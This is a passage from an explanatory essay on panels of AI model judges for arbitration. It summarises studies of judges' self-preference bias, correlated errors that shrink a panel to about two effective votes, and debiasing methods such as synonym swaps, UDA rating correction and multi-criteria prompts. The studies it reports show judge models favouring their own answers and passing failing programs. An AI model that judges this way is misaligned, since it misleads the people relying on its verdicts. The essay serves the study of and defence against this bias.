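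Real panels fall between these extremes, and recent measurements put them nearer the second than their size suggests. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models label the relationship between short texts, such as whether one statement follows from another. Measured by how their errors coincided, the 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes. The paper cites an earlier finding that nine judges were also worth about two. A standard formula from survey statistics helps to explain why extra judges add so little:

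effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With 32 judges and a correlation of 0.48, the result is 2.0, and adding more judges could never raise it above 1 ÷ 0.48, or about 2.1. If the three judges in the example acted as a single judge in 48% of cases and independently in the rest, their errors would have that same correlation, and their majority would be wrong about 15% of the time.

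This counts against the Wolters Kluwer article's suggestion that panels of perhaps dozens of models could average out individual leanings. The article, written by people who work for or advise Kleros, the platform that handled the Lemon disputes, asks whether parties would then still need a way to challenge a model. Averaging removes only the leanings that differ between models, so a tendency that most of them share, such as demanding more documents than a small builder keeps, would remain however large the panel.

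### What a panel does to self-preference

Pombal and colleagues tested whether a panel would reduce self-preference. The panel had one large model from each of five families (Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude) and decided by majority vote whether programs passed their tests. The overestimation ratio for GPT-5's programs was 20 with GPT-5 as the only judge and 4.2 with the panel. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs, the ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On simple instructions, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

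GPT-5's vote alone can't account for the remaining 4.2. A majority of five takes three votes, so whenever the panel passed a failing GPT-5 program, at least two models from other families had also passed it. On tests that every model's program had failed, where the right verdict was always "fail", the five judges still tended to wrongly pass the same programs.

Pombal and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to good judges and secondarily to a variety of model families, but their analysis doesn't really support this. Across 2,497 possible panels, it relates each panel's make-up to the average of its members' individual ratios, not to the ratio for the panel's majority verdicts. Panels with more accurate members had *higher* average ratios.

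Li and colleagues give some reason to value variety in a panel. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panels became 25% to 56% more diverse by the paper's measure and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The strong models they removed had mostly duplicated one another. A tribunal would need a set of cases with known answers to find such swaps, and the best panel for one kind of dispute may not suit another.

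It should also leave the drafter's model off the panel. Suppose the claim is unsound, the drafter's model would accept it 60% of the time, and each outside judge would accept it 20% of the time, independently. A panel of the drafter's model and two outsiders accepts the claim in

0.6 × (1 − 0.8²) + 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.232

or 23% of cases, compared with 10.4% for three outsiders. As with the panels in the résumé study, a drop from 60% to 23% looks impressive until one asks what the other judges could have done without the biased one.

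Panels that award sums of money also need protection against a single extreme award. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, in *RoPoLL*, prove that one malfunctioning judge can bias a panel's average score without limit. If four judges award 80,000 dollars and the fifth adds a zero by mistake and awards 800,000, the average is 224,000. The median, the middle figure when the awards are in order, is still 80,000.

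### Disguising the author

The tribunal could keep the same judge but make the drafter harder to recognise. Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. This made the judges less able to recognise their own answers and less likely to choose them when those answers were wrong. People rated 500 of the altered answers as equal in quality to the originals. The same changes had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer.

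Mahbub and Feng then tried a seemingly stronger version, in which the judge paraphrased its rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. Recognition and harmful self-preference both went up. Their explanation is that once the style was the same, only the content differed, and the judge chose the answer it agreed with. It's also possible that a judge paraphrases an answer badly when it thinks the answer is wrong.

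Style still affected the stronger models' judgments. When the researchers attached a judge's own reasoning to the rival's correct choice, and the rival's reasoning to the judge's wrong one, the three stronger judges became more likely to pick the correct choice.

These results are fairly consistent with the earlier finding that rewriting both answers in a third model's style removes part of the bias. If the tribunal wants to reword the claim and the reply, neither the drafter nor the judge should do it. Swapping two words is safer in a legal document than a full paraphrase, but someone still has to check that neither word carries legal weight. Using synonyms also doesn't change points of substance, such as the date from which interest runs.

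### Correcting the scores

Another approach leaves the judge and the text alone and adjusts the verdicts afterwards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, do this for rankings. Ten models answered 500 prompts and judged one another's answers in pairs. Each judge's verdicts fed an Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K*, which is normally fixed, sets how much a single comparison counts. If *K* is 32 and two models have equal ratings, the expected result is 0.5 and the winner gains 16 points.

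UDA, short for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, lets a small neural network choose *K* and soften the result for each comparison. The steps are:

1. Convert both answers, and the answer the judge itself gives to the prompt, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and style.
2. Calculate how closely the two answers resemble each other and the judge's own answer.
3. From these figures, have the network set *K* and replace the 1 or 0 with a value in between.
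4. Update the ratings, and train the network to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges' ordinary ratings.

If the winning answer looks suspiciously like the judge's own, the network might set *K* to 10 and the result to 0.7. The winner then gains 2 points instead of 16.

With UDA, the spread between judges' ratings on 100 new prompts fell by 63%, and their average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. This gain is more impressive because the training used no human labels. But averaging the uncorrected ratings of all ten judges gave a correlation of 0.89, so anyone who can run all ten would do better to average them. UDA is more useful for improving a single judge after training.

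Agreement between judges can also be misleading. When the researchers removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges' ratings converged slightly more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, below its starting value. Zhang and colleagues call this a "false consensus" and acknowledge that UDA could reinforce a bias most of the judges share. The method also works on ratings built from many comparisons, so it has no obvious use in a single building dispute.

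Yang and colleagues change the judge's instructions instead. The judge compares two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins on at least three of the five wins overall. This makes a familiar style less likely to influence the whole verdict. The method removed just under a third of the bias on average, without any training or access to the model's internals.

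A fixed correction, such as taking five points off any work by the judge's own model, would be worse than none for some judges. Of the 20 models that Yang and colleagues tested, eight clearly favoured their own answers over equally good ones, but nine clearly favoured the other models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers. A tribunal would do better to test candidate judges first. Yang and colleagues require a judge to pick the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with an obvious winner, so that a judge that guesses doesn't pass as fair. They then look for a small bias in either direction.

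Retraining the judge might go further. Pombal and colleagues suggest it as a possible remedy but did not test it. In the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, training a model to recognise its own summaries increased its preference for them, so training could perhaps also reduce such a preference. However, a tribunal that rents a commercial model usually can't change its weights. A judge trained to give its own work lower scores might also become biased against it.

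### When a program or a person should decide

If a program can check something, a model's opinion of it adds little. Running the programming tests would have caught every failure that GPT-5 overlooked. In the builder's case, a spreadsheet can add up the invoices and calculate the interest, but a person has to interpret the contract clause and enter the 30 days.

A person should also decide questions on which the judges disagree. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference fell when they dropped the criteria that most divided the judges. A tribunal can't drop a disputed invoice, but it can refer it to a human arbitrator. Disagreement between judges is a better reason to refer a question than a single judge's low confidence. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a scheme by Jung and colleagues that starts with a cheap model and moves to a stronger one when the first model's confidence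 is low. That scheme would never move to the stronger model if the first one confidently repeated its own misreading.

Unanimous rulings need some checking too, because the models may all have made the same mistake. If 5% of unanimous rulings are wrong, a person who checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The checker should reach a view on each case before seeing the panel's answer, because seeing it first can influence their own.

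How much human time is worth spending depends on what is at stake. At 10% a year, 30 extra days of interest on $100,000 costs the owner about $822. Paying a lawyer to review the whole file could easily cost more than that, but reading one clause takes a few minutes.
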